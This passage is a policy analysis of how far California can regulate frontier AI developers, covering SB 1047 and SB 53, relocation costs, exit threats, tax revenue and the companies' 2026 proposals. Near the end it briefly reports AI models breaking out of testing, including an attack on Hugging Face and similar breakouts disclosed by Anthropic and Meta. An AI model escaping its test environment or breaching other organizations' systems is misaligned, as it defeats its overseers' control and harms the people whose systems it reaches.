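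California could reduce its dependence on Amazon by requiring developers, in advance, to include a shutdown clause in every computing contract. Amazon would then have to cut off a model when a designated safety officer or independent verifier asked. The state would be using its power over a San Francisco company to obtain a commitment from a Seattle one. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated computing providers directly by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training promptly, wherever the customer was.

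### Do distant servers matter?

One view is that people have control, so it makes little difference where the servers are. The training run supports this view for almost everything California does now. Staff write the frameworks and incident reports and decide to skip tests, and an engineer can stop a job in Indiana as easily as one in the same building. A state with the data center but none of the staff would be in a weaker position in most investigations. Tennessee could shut down Colossus 2, but it would learn little about Grok by inspecting the building.

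The view fails in two situations. The more obvious is an emergency in which the developer refuses to act or has lost control, because the state then needs someone who can cut the power. The other is verifying compliance, for example with a California limit on how much computing a developer could use to let models improve themselves. Staff and internal logs would be the best evidence, but an inspector who suspected the logs were false would want to compare them with the chips' power use and Amazon's billing records. That evidence belongs to companies with less reason to cooperate with California.

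### Moving the decisive steps on paper

Some also claim that a developer could escape California's rules by filing a few corporate documents. For example, a San Francisco company could write code that stops training at 10^26 operations. A new Nevada subsidiary could then rent the computers, remove the limit and start the run, and the San Francisco company could say it never trained a frontier model.

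This would do little to avoid SB 53. The Nevada company would be a frontier developer, because the definition has no location test, and its affiliates' revenue would probably make it a large frontier developer. If people in San Francisco planned the run and told the Nevada company when to start, they would also struggle to deny that their own company initiated it. The attorney general could still subpoena their emails in California.

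The subsidiary would have better arguments that a California court lacks jurisdiction over it and that the law does not cover its conduct. Those arguments depend on the subsidiary making real decisions. Under the *Hertz* nerve center test, its principal place of business might move to Las Vegas if a director there could refuse to start the run and had a technical staff able to judge it, but not if the director signed whatever San Francisco sent.

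A developer can use a subsidiary to protect its money more easily than to hide its decisions. Courts do not normally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's penalties unless the parent has abused the separation between them, for example by leaving the subsidiary without enough assets to meet its debts. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so hardly any developer would create a subsidiary to avoid them. If California adopted fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars, more developers would consider it.

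Legislators could close most of these gaps by extending the definition of a developer to any company that directs or controls the training of a frontier model, and by counting affiliates' computing together, as SB 53 already does with their revenue. The San Francisco company would then have the duties itself, regardless of what the Nevada company had signed. It would have to give up control of the training to fall outside the definition, and relocate the people who make the decisions to move those decisions out of California.

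## What relocating would cost and which rules it would escape

Relocating can mean anything from filing a form in Texas to moving several thousand researchers there. Cheap moves hardly change which California rules apply to a developer, while expensive ones remove more of the state's power over it. Even then, California can still penalize what the company tells customers in the state unless the company also stops serving them.

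### Five ways to leave

The table lists five moves, each taken separately, for a developer that now has its executives, researchers and many of its customers in California. The costs are rough estimates for a company with a few thousand employees. Charity supervision matters only if a nonprofit is involved, as with OpenAI.

| Move | Rough cost | SB 53 transparency duties | Employment law | Charity supervision | Unfair competition law | Taxes |
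| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the state of incorporation | A few million dollars | Continue | Continues | Continues | Continues | Almost no change |
| Change the official headquarters | Under $1 million | Continue | Continues | Continues | Continues | Almost no change |
| Move the executives | Tens of millions of dollars | Continue | Ends for those who move | Continues | Continues for sales to Californians | State loses tax on executives' future pay |
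| Move the research staff | Billions of dollars | Continue | Ends for those who move | Continues if the charity still operates or has assets there | Continues for sales to Californians | State loses tax on researchers' future pay; company loses research credit |
| End sales to Californians | All profit from those customers | Continue | Continues | Continues | Ends for new sales, but not for conduct in the state | Company owes much less corporate income tax |

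Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024. This kind of move does little to reduce California's power over frontier developers, because the leading ones are already incorporated outside California.

Moving the official headquarters may require only a lease and some paperwork, but California courts keep general jurisdiction over the company until the people who direct it leave too. OpenAI's 2025 agreement would also require it to notify the attorney general.

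Moving the executives costs much more, but it may involve only a few dozen people. It can end general jurisdiction and put executives who disobey a court beyond the reach of California officers. The researchers and most of the evidence would still be in the state.

If the research staff move out of California, the state's employment law, including most of its whistleblower protection, stops covering their future work. A large employer must usually give workers and the state 60 days' notice before moving substantially all of a site's operations 100 miles or more, which would give competitors two months to recruit employees who did not want to move.

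A developer can escape rules that apply because of sales only by ending its sales in California. A company with its headquarters, executives and laboratory in Austin still has to follow California's unfair competition law when it advertises to Californians. Leaving the California market would be expensive, because the state produces about a seventh of American economic output and its software companies are probably heavy users of AI coding tools. The developer would also have to stop cloud companies from reselling its models there, and the attorney general would still have four years to sue over earlier misleading statements.

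SB 53 still applies in every row because it defines a frontier developer without regard to location. A developer that made all five moves would have a strong argument that California cannot regulate conduct with no remaining connection to the state. Until a developer has made all five, each move mainly makes the law harder to enforce.

### Why researchers gather in a few places

AI companies could find cheaper offices almost anywhere else. They pay for the Bay Area partly because inventors seem to do better work near others in their field. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors and found that the ten largest clusters in computer science had 69 percent of American inventors in the field. When an inventor moved to a city with a large cluster, the number and quality of their patents increased.

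Following the same people makes it less likely that inventors in big clusters are more productive only because those clusters attract better inventors. Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where the photography company Kodak declined and the local cluster shrank for reasons unrelated to most other inventors. Inventors at other companies there became about a fifth less productive than inventors elsewhere.

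The average effect of cluster size is smaller. Moretti's main estimate implies that an inventor who moves to a cluster one-tenth the size will produce about 14 percent fewer patents a year. For a laboratory of 3,000 researchers, that would be like losing 420 of them. But patents are a poor measure of AI research, much of which companies keep secret, and 3,000 researchers moving together would bring part of the cluster with them.

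Taxes, by contrast, give researchers a reason to leave California. A researcher who earns $2 million a year in wages owes California roughly $240,000 in state income tax and would owe Texas none. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson 2017) measured how scientists respond to such differences. It used patents from 1976 to 2010 to track "star scientists", those in the top 5 percent by number of patents, and compared migration between each pair of states before and after tax changes.

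Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that when after-tax income in one state rises by 1 percent relative to another, the net flow of star scientists toward it eventually rises by about 1.8 percent. The total number living in the state grows by only about 0.4 percent a year. If AI researchers respond similarly, a 3,000-person California laboratory would lose about 12 people a year after a state tax increase that cut their after-tax income by 1 percent.

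California has had higher taxes than Texas for decades without emptying Silicon Valley. Between 1997 and 2006, an average of 25 star scientists a year moved from California to Texas and 26 moved the other way. Moretti and Wilson attribute California's appeal partly to its established clusters, which outweigh its high taxes for many scientists.

Corporate taxes give a developer even less reason to move its laboratory. The study found that these taxes had no effect on scientists' migration in states that tax companies based only on where they make their sales, as California now does for most companies.

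Star scientists are unusually willing to move. In 2006, 6.5 percent of them changed states, compared with 1.7 percent of American adults. A developer that relocates could still lose them, because they can also readily change employers. They may not even have to move to do so, since California's ban on noncompete agreements lets a researcher who refuses to go to Texas join a Bay Area competitor the next day.

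Money and office space are concentrated in the Bay Area too. According to Carta, companies there attract about half of American AI startup funding, so a researcher who does not want to relocate can also look for investors nearby. Anthropic and OpenAI have been leasing more offices in San Francisco. *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX’s growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI has expanded its Palo Alto space to nearly 200,000 square feet since late 2025.

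### How many people follow their office

The federal government carried out the best-documented relocations of research staff. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture moved most positions at two research agencies from Washington, D.C., to Kansas City: the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. Staff had about four months to decide whether to move.

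The Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020) reports that about 75 percent of the employees asked to move declined and left. Four months after the relocation, the agencies had roughly a third of their full staff. An association of agricultural economists estimated that the move would cost $83 million to $182 million, including the lost value of research by people who resigned. That is roughly $150,000 to $330,000 for each of the 547 positions due to move, at agencies that pay far less than an AI laboratory.

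Losing a whole team can do more damage than the same number of resignations spread across an organization. According to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*, a union representative said the Economic Research Service had shelved a two-year project on honeybees and other pollinators because everyone working on it had left. An AI developer could face the same problem if the few people who understood one part of its training system refused to relocate.

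*Agency Relocations* (2022), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that staffing and productivity had largely recovered by September 2021, two years after the move, although most of the employees were new and had less experience at the agencies. A two-year recovery would be long for an AI developer, which might release several generations of models in that time.

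People who agree to move may also change their minds. The federal Bureau of Land Management announced in 2019 that it would move its headquarters to Colorado and other jobs to offices across the West. According to GAO, 179 employees had to relocate. By January 2020, 90 had accepted and 81 had declined or left. The Hill's *Bureau of Land Management exodus* reports a later count, apparently of a larger group, in which only 41 people moved and 287 retired or left by the end of 2020.

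GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021) found that headquarters vacancies rose by about 169 percent after the announcement of the move. Staff said that the vacancies delayed policy decisions and that borrowing people from state offices left those offices short-staffed. In September 2021, the government announced that the headquarters would return to Washington.

Private companies can keep more of their staff through a move because they can offer more notice and money. Nissan moved its American headquarters from the Los Angeles area to Tennessee in 2006, and about 42 percent of employees went with it. Toyota announced a similar move to Texas in 2014 but gave many staff several years to prepare, and around 70 percent agreed to go. A frontier developer could match Toyota's terms, but its researchers would have better offers from competitors than most car company employees had.

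### What Tesla, SpaceX, X and xAI moved

The closest examples are Elon Musk's companies, several of which officially left California but kept important work there. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in December 2021. It kept its Fremont car factory and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023.

California could still enforce its rules against Tesla after the company moved its headquarters. Two months after the move, the state's civil rights agency sued Tesla over alleged racial discrimination at the Fremont factory. The Department of Motor Vehicles also pursued the company for marketing its driver assistance system as "Autopilot". In December 2025, the department threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state for 30 days, and Tesla changed its marketing. The discrimination case depended on Tesla having workers in California, but the department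 could have made its threat even if the company had no factory or engineers there.

Musk announced in July 2024 that the social network X and SpaceX would move to Texas. X made Bastrop, near Austin, its official headquarters. It closed its San Francisco office but told the staff there to work from San Jose and Palo Alto, where they remained under California employment law. That November, X sued to block a California law on election deepfakes, which still applied to it because it had users in the state. X eventually won on federal grounds unrelated to where it was based.

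SpaceX kept even more of its business in California. Boswell and colleagues report that it still employs more than 6,000 people at its old headquarters in Hawthorne, near Los Angeles. SpaceX counted just over 22,000 full-time employees in March 2026, so more than a quarter of them work in Hawthorne. Several hundred employees and their families live at Starbase, the new headquarters. In April 2026, SpaceX bought another six acres in Hawthorne for $22 million.

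The move did free SpaceX from one small California rule, the minimum salary for employees who do not receive overtime. The company had tied Musk's base salary to that minimum before relocating, and has since kept his salary at $54,080.

xAI shows how little a Texas parent can change. Even after the merger, SpaceX calls Palo Alto the corporate headquarters of its AI operations and has a long-term lease there. The engineers who design and train Grok, its main AI model, work at the site. SpaceX explains that it chose Silicon Valley "to attract and retain top AI research talent".

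The laboratory was still there in October 2026, when demonstrators gathered outside on Page Mill Road to protest against Musk's politics and companies. *“SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go” Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters* (Liu and Lindberg, 2026) reports that one protester thought few people had known who occupied the building because it had no sign.

The Palo Alto researchers remain under California employment law. SpaceX tells investors that SB 53 may impose requirements on developers. The AI subsidiary could dispute that California courts have general jurisdiction over it if Musk runs the laboratory from Texas.

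These cases suggest that a company can officially leave California within months but takes much longer to move its technical staff, if it moves them at all. Musk has strong political reasons to leave and plenty of space in Texas, yet he has expanded the Palo Alto laboratory. A developer whose executives were happier in California would probably need a stronger financial reason to move its researchers.

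### The cost of moving 3,000 researchers

To estimate how much a developer would have to gain from relocating to justify the expense, suppose it orders 3,000 researchers to move from San Francisco to Austin. Assume that replacing each researcher who refuses costs $2 million, mainly in recruitment, signing bonuses and stock, and that moving each one who accepts costs $150,000. Senior researchers could cost much more to replace.

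The value of lost time is harder to estimate. A developer keeps paying for computers when its research slows down, so rental prices give a rough measure. *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, runs through May 2029. The example uses $1 billion for each full month of research lost.

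| | 25% refuse | 50% refuse | 75% refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers to replace | 750 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| Cost of replacing them | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Cost of moving the others | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Months of research lost | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of delay | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$3.8 billion** | **$7.2 billion** | **$12.6 billion** |

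The left column resembles Toyota's experience, and the right column resembles the Department of Agriculture's. In all three cases, delay costs more than replacing people, and moving and housing expenses are a small part of the total. The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. With half the researchers refusing to move, the total would fall from $7.2 billion to about $5 billion if each cost only $500,000 to replace, and rise to $19.2 billion if each cost $10 million.

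The company might recover some of the money through lower pay, since researchers in Texas keep more of what they earn. If it saved $100,000 per researcher each year, or $300 million in total, it would need 24 years to recover $7.2 billion. Cheaper offices would help, but offices are a small expense for a company that spends $1 billion a month on computers.

In the earlier cost model, these totals are the cost of moving a regulated activity. No developer would pay them to avoid SB 53, because $7.2 billion would cover the maximum penalty for 7,200 violations. The recommended cap on letting AI models design their successors could give a developer a stronger reason to move. If the cap slowed its research by the equivalent of eight months, it would cost the developer $8 billion by the same measure, more than the move in the middle column. But the developer would still gain nothing by moving if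 the Legislature applied the cap to every company that sells to Californians.

This comparison leaves out the damage from falling behind competitors. A developer that lost four months by relocating might also permanently lose customers. A rule that delayed only California companies by four months could have the same effect, so including this damage would raise both the cost of leaving and the cost of complying.

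A sudden move is also the most expensive way to leave. A developer that planned to grow from 3,000 researchers to 6,000 could put every new employee in Austin and have half its research staff outside California without asking anyone to relocate. It would have to coordinate two laboratories and might hire less experienced people, but it would avoid most of the costs in the table. State officials might not notice until much of the work they wanted to oversee was happening in Texas.

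### Are the costs falling?

Remote work helps employers keep people who do not want to move. Government Executive (2023) reports that the two agriculture agencies rebuilt their staff partly by offering more remote work during the pandemic. Officials said in 2022 that flexibility about location had helped them recruit. An AI developer could move its headquarters to Texas and let reluctant researchers work from home in Oakland.

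Researchers who stayed in California and worked remotely after their company moved its headquarters would still be within reach of the state's employment law and subpoenas. Remote work therefore helps a company move its headquarters much more than it helps the company escape rules that follow employees.

Offices elsewhere, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's in London, can solve that problem by letting a company offer researchers a choice of places to go. Expanding an office with experienced managers is easier than starting one, and a developer could move a team whenever it began a new project. Boswell and colleagues find that SpaceX does something similar with its factories, tending to buy, build and hire where it already has a presence. For AI researchers, though, SpaceX has expanded in Palo Alto.

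The most important change may be that AI systems are doing more of the research. SpaceX and Tesla are developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to take over computer work from coding to managing a business. Agents run in data centers, so they don't tie a developer to San Francisco the way employees with homes and families there do. If a developer that now needs 3,000 researchers needed only 300, it would have far fewer people to persuade to move and could afford to offer each of them much more.

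The cost of moving might fall proportionally less than the number of staff. Suppose half of the 300 refuse to move, and each costs $10 million to replace because the remaining jobs are so important. Replacing them would cost $1.5 billion, half the corresponding figure for 3,000 researchers. If the developer lost only one month of research but was spending $2 billion a month on computers, the total would be about $3.5 billion. The company could move more easily than before, but only a very expensive rule would make moving worthwhile.

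## Threats to leave California and the state's response

A company makes an exit threat when it states or implies that it will leave if a decision goes against it. The threat can work even as a bluff, because legislators don't know the company's real costs. In 2024, companies, investors and members of Congress warned of departures if SB 1047 became law, and Newsom vetoed it. But they also raised many other objections, and two years later OpenAI and Anthropic were asking California for rules much like those in the bill.

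### What opponents of SB 1047 said about leaving

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for serious risks, be able to shut them down, and have an outside auditor check their compliance every year (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*).

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21, 2024, to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not say that OpenAI itself would move. Kwon spent most of the letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security.

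Kwon took his most specific warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), Lofgren described "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Companies could do either without moving their laboratories. The leading developers had already incorporated outside California, and a company that withholds a model from the state loses customers there but can keep its offices. Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe, where the company kept its offices.

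The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed argument that companies might leave. It told Wiener that SB 1047 could be another decision that "pushes tech companies out of California" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), and listed Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states. Apple had announced a campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in Cupertino, so it was expanding outside California rather than leaving.

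Trade groups connected the warning to the state budget. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* predicted that companies would flee, "taking their tax revenue with them", and that the threat of perjury charges would force developers out. Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one that August, so the perjury argument no longer applied by the legislature's final vote. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of groups said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

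Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, also urged a veto. Government Technology quotes them as saying the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy" with little public safety benefit. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi argued it would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Musk had announced in July that two of his companies would move to Texas, so the executive who was actually leaving California supported the bill.

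### Wiener's reply and the missing clause

Senator Scott Wiener told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that moving would not help, because the duties applied to developers "doing business in California", wherever they were based. A company could escape them only by giving up the whole California market. His office repeated the point in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) and called the prediction of departures a "tired argument", which the industry had also made about the state's privacy law.

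The comparison was only partly fair, because a company can't escape the privacy law by moving its offices, whereas developers could train and test models anywhere.

Nine days before Wiener wrote to Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz had also found a problem with his argument, pointing out that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in California. Because courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct elsewhere, the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving. Wiener was describing how he intended the bill to work, while the firm was predicting how a court might read it. The firm was right about the missing clause but too confident about its effect, because a developer that left and kept its California customers would still have risked a lawsuit over whether the law applied. Wiener could have settled the question by expressly covering anyone who offered a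 model to Californians.

The penalties alone would hardly have justified a move. According to Andreessen Horowitz, they were 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $500 million of computing, that would be $50 million and then $150 million, while the earlier estimates for moving 3,000 researchers started at $3.8 billion. Developers were smaller in 2024 and could have moved for less, but they would still have needed a reason beyond the fines. The attorney general's proposed power to seek a model's shutdown or deletion was a stronger reason, because a developer could lose far more from such an order than from a fine.

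### The reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models could be just as dangerous. He did not mention companies leaving California. The table compares his reasons with the main arguments of the bill's opponents.

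| Argument against SB 1047 | Who made it | Newsom's position in the veto message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies or their staff would leave | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Chamber of Progress, Lofgren | Not mentioned |
| The federal government should regulate frontier models | OpenAI | Disagreed that California had no role |
| The threshold was wrong | Andreessen Horowitz, because it could cover startups | Agreed, but because it ignored dangerous smaller models |
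| The science of AI safety was too immature | Lofgren | Partly agreed, and asked for rules based on evidence |
| Rules should target misuse, not development | NetChoice's coalition, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly agreed, and wanted rules to consider how people use a system |
| Open-source developers would suffer | Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz | Not mentioned |
| The bill would slow innovation | Nearly all opponents | Agreed that it might |

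Newsom gave OpenAI the veto it wanted but rejected its main argument. He wrote in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Mintz attributes to him a concern about a global race, but that concern does not appear in the message.

Newsom opened his explanation of the veto by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had their presence in mind. If he vetoed the bill because companies threatened to leave, he would have had little reason to admit it. He also faced plenty of other pressure. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Roll Call (2024) describes the critics who urged a veto as an eclectic mix, ranging from Google to Mozilla, which supports open-source software. The veto could have resulted from fear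 of departures, lobbying, the opposition of senior Democrats or real disagreement with the threshold.

### How SB 53 became law

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. Developers did not have to be able to shut a model down or undergo annual audits. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this before the final vote. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The bill kept the published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented these as recommendations of the expert group that Newsom had convened. The bill was therefore lighter partly because that group emphasized transparency, not only because of lobbying.

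In 2025, OpenAI publicly argued that new state duties would be duplicative. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to align its rules with "emerging global standards" and said it intended to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* describes this as a request to treat companies that follow the European code as complying with California's requirements. OpenAI also subpoenaed documents about SB 53 from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on the bill at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors.

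Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, shortly before the Legislature passed it. The press reported that month that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over the company's restructuring rather than SB 53. Newsom signed the bill despite these reports.

No leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters out of California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all expanded in the Bay Area. But SB 53 is a poor test of whether companies would leave, because complying with it costs them little. If legislators had weakened the bill because they feared departures, the result would also have been a modest law and no departures.

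### How much tax California could lose

Threats to leave have some force because California depends on taxes from well-paid people. Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats*, a Bloomberg article from January 2026, reports that AI had raised an estimated $10 billion in income tax withheld by companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet. That is about 3 percent of the state's roughly $320 billion budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office called this revenue the "lone bright spot" in a grim forecast.

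The $10 billion covers far more than frontier developers. Apple and Nvidia have benefited from the AI boom, but their main businesses are devices and chips. Tax records are confidential, so the public cannot tell how much of it comes from staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Much of this income depends on share prices. When employees receive shares as pay, the value counts as wages and the employer withholds tax. Shareholders also owe California tax on any profit when they sell. In December 2023, the Legislative Analyst's Office reported that income tax collections had fallen by 25 percent in the 2022–23 budget year, after technology shares fell. Adam Kovacevich, who leads Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg that unexpected revenue from Nvidia's rising share price turned the state's projected deficit into a surplus in 2024. In November 2025, the analyst's office forecast a shortfall of nearly $18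 billion for 2026–27 even with the AI boom, and warned that the stock market might be overheated.

A market fall would probably cost the state more than one developer's departure. At the earlier figure of about $240,000 each in state income tax, 3,000 researchers would pay $720 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of the budget. If half refused to move and found similar jobs in California, the state would lose $360 million. A 25 percent fall in the $10 billion in revenue from AI would cost the state $2.5 billion.

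California can also keep taxing some income after people leave. It taxes stock awards based on the share of the work that employees did in the state while earning them. But when founders sell shares they already own, the profit is generally taxable where they live at the time. The state therefore has the most to lose if its richest shareholders leave, which they can do without moving their companies.

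Newsom has treated the revenue as a reason for caution. "Where do you think this money comes from?" he asked Bloomberg. Catherine Bracy, who leads TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, called the threat of leaving "the ace up their sleeves" and said companies used it often. Trade groups also use budget estimates against individual bills. Chamber of Progress claimed that a bill requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data would cost the state at least $381 million.

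### The billionaire tax

Some founders did move their homes, but not their companies, out of California in 2025 and 2026 because of a proposed wealth tax. A healthcare workers' union proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the worldwide wealth of California residents worth more than $1 billion. The measure qualified in June for the November 2026 ballot and became Proposition 40.

The measure applied to billionaires who were California residents on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so those who wanted to be certain of avoiding it had to leave before they knew whether it would pass. Google co-founder Larry Page started cutting ties with the state in 2025 and spent $173 million on a Miami compound, according to Lake (2026), in *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California*. Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, and the investor Peter Thiel also left,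 according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Larry Page, Sergey Brin, and Peter Thiel All Fled California's Billionaire Tax*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stayed despite a possible tax bill of $8 billion. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril, opposed the tax but also stayed, according to Burleigh (2026), in *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California*.

The departures were large enough to matter to the state budget. Jaros and Rauh (2026) estimated in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* that publicly confirmed moves had removed nearly 30 percent of the wealth the tax would have covered. They expected the tax to raise about $30 billion, compared with the $100 billion its supporters projected. They also estimated that California's billionaires paid $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion a year in state income tax, and that losing much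 of this permanently would leave the state $38.9 billion worse off. The $38.9 billion figure depends heavily on how long the billionaires stay away. Some may return now that the tax has failed, but California will lose income tax from those who do not, without collecting the wealth tax.

Alphabet is still based in Mountain View, although Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have moved away. The company arranged to expand its Miami office from 10,000 square feet to about 45,000, partly because of the founders' new homes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Google quadruples Miami office space as Larry Page, Sergey Brin flee Calif* (Herzlich, 2026). The expanded office is less than a quarter of the size of xAI's space in Palo Alto. Page and Brin control most of Alphabet's votes and could press for a bigger move, but their personal moves do not weaken California's authority over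 the company.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026) reports that Newsom opposed the measure from early on and tried to keep it off the ballot. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets and can be undone only by another ballot measure.

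Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax, and the early departures made this easy to believe. But opponents also outspent supporters by ten to one, and groups such as the California Teachers Association argued that a one-time tax would not fix the state's finances. Voters were evidently willing to risk some high earners leaving, since in the same election they indefinitely extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, which many AI researchers pay.

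### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for signs that they could break through another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The July attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53's reporting rules had not covered, closely matches this description. But the proposed rule might still not cover a model that escaped its test and damaged only its developer's own systems.

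Newsom's September order then invited ideas for stronger laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's reply of October 15. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report serious risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Anthropic also wanted outside auditors to work inside the leading companies. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly, so auditors would have less reason to please the companies they check.

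OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. The table compares the two companies' positions with the bills of 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | OpenAI in 2026 | Anthropic in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Supports | Supports, along with narrower steps such as stopping one agent |
| Outside auditors | Required every year | Not required | Supports, inside companies | Supports, inside companies |
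| Court orders to stop a dangerous model | Attorney general could ask | No specific power | Did not support | Supports |

OpenAI now supports outside auditors and shutdown controls, both of which were in SB 1047, the bill it opposed in 2024. Anthropic's position has changed less, because by August 2024 it already thought that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms. Anthropic's court-order proposal would also cover unreleased models, for which the state's leverage over developers headquartered there matters most.

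OpenAI changed its approach to chatbot rules as well. In early 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce warned that banning minors from chatbots could "easily push the AI industry out of California". That September, Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law requires age verification and parental controls, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. OpenAI supported the law after tense negotiations. The law does not ban minors from chatbots, so the industry may have gained something by objecting. But moving to Texas would not have exempted a company from a ban if it kept its young users in California.

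### Why the companies changed their position

The safety incidents explain the timing best. OpenAI made its request about a month after the attack on Hugging Face and designed the proposed rule around that kind of attack. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed similar breakouts. But Anthropic had supported state legislation before the incidents, and OpenAI was already negotiating over chatbots, so the incidents are only part of the explanation.

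Public opinion probably explains more of the change on chatbots than on frontier models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Bloomberg that lobbying does not stop legislators when the harms are so visible. In January 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media was collecting signatures for a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, and OpenAI was preparing a competing one. OpenAI therefore had good reason to help write a law before voters passed one. There is less evidence that similar pressure led either company to recommend auditors or court orders.

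Both companies would also benefit from one set of rules. OpenAI asked for federal rules in 2024 and for harmonized ones in 2025, so its support for a strong California law that other states could copy is more consistent with its earlier position than it looks. Having no state rules was ceasing to be an option anyway. New York had built on SB 53, and in 2026 Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Once several states have such laws, a developer gains little by leaving one of them. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which suggests it does not see California's rules as a substitute for national ones.

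The companies may also never have seriously intended to leave over a safety law. OpenAI did not say in 2024 that it would, and the later expansions and the high cost of relocating make a bluff plausible. A bluff would explain why the companies stayed, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more regulation, since they could have stayed and kept opposing new rules. The incidents and the wish for common rules together explain those requests better.

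It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed California's policy. They came before a veto and a much weaker law, but so did heavy lobbying, opposition from senior Democrats and an expert report that favored transparency. Private letters and meetings might show which of these mattered most to Newsom, but California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence. The Legislature's debate over the November 2026 proposals will be a better test than SB 53 was, because a cap on using AI models to design their successors could harm a developer enough to make a threat to leave believable.

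## Constitutional limits and federal preemption

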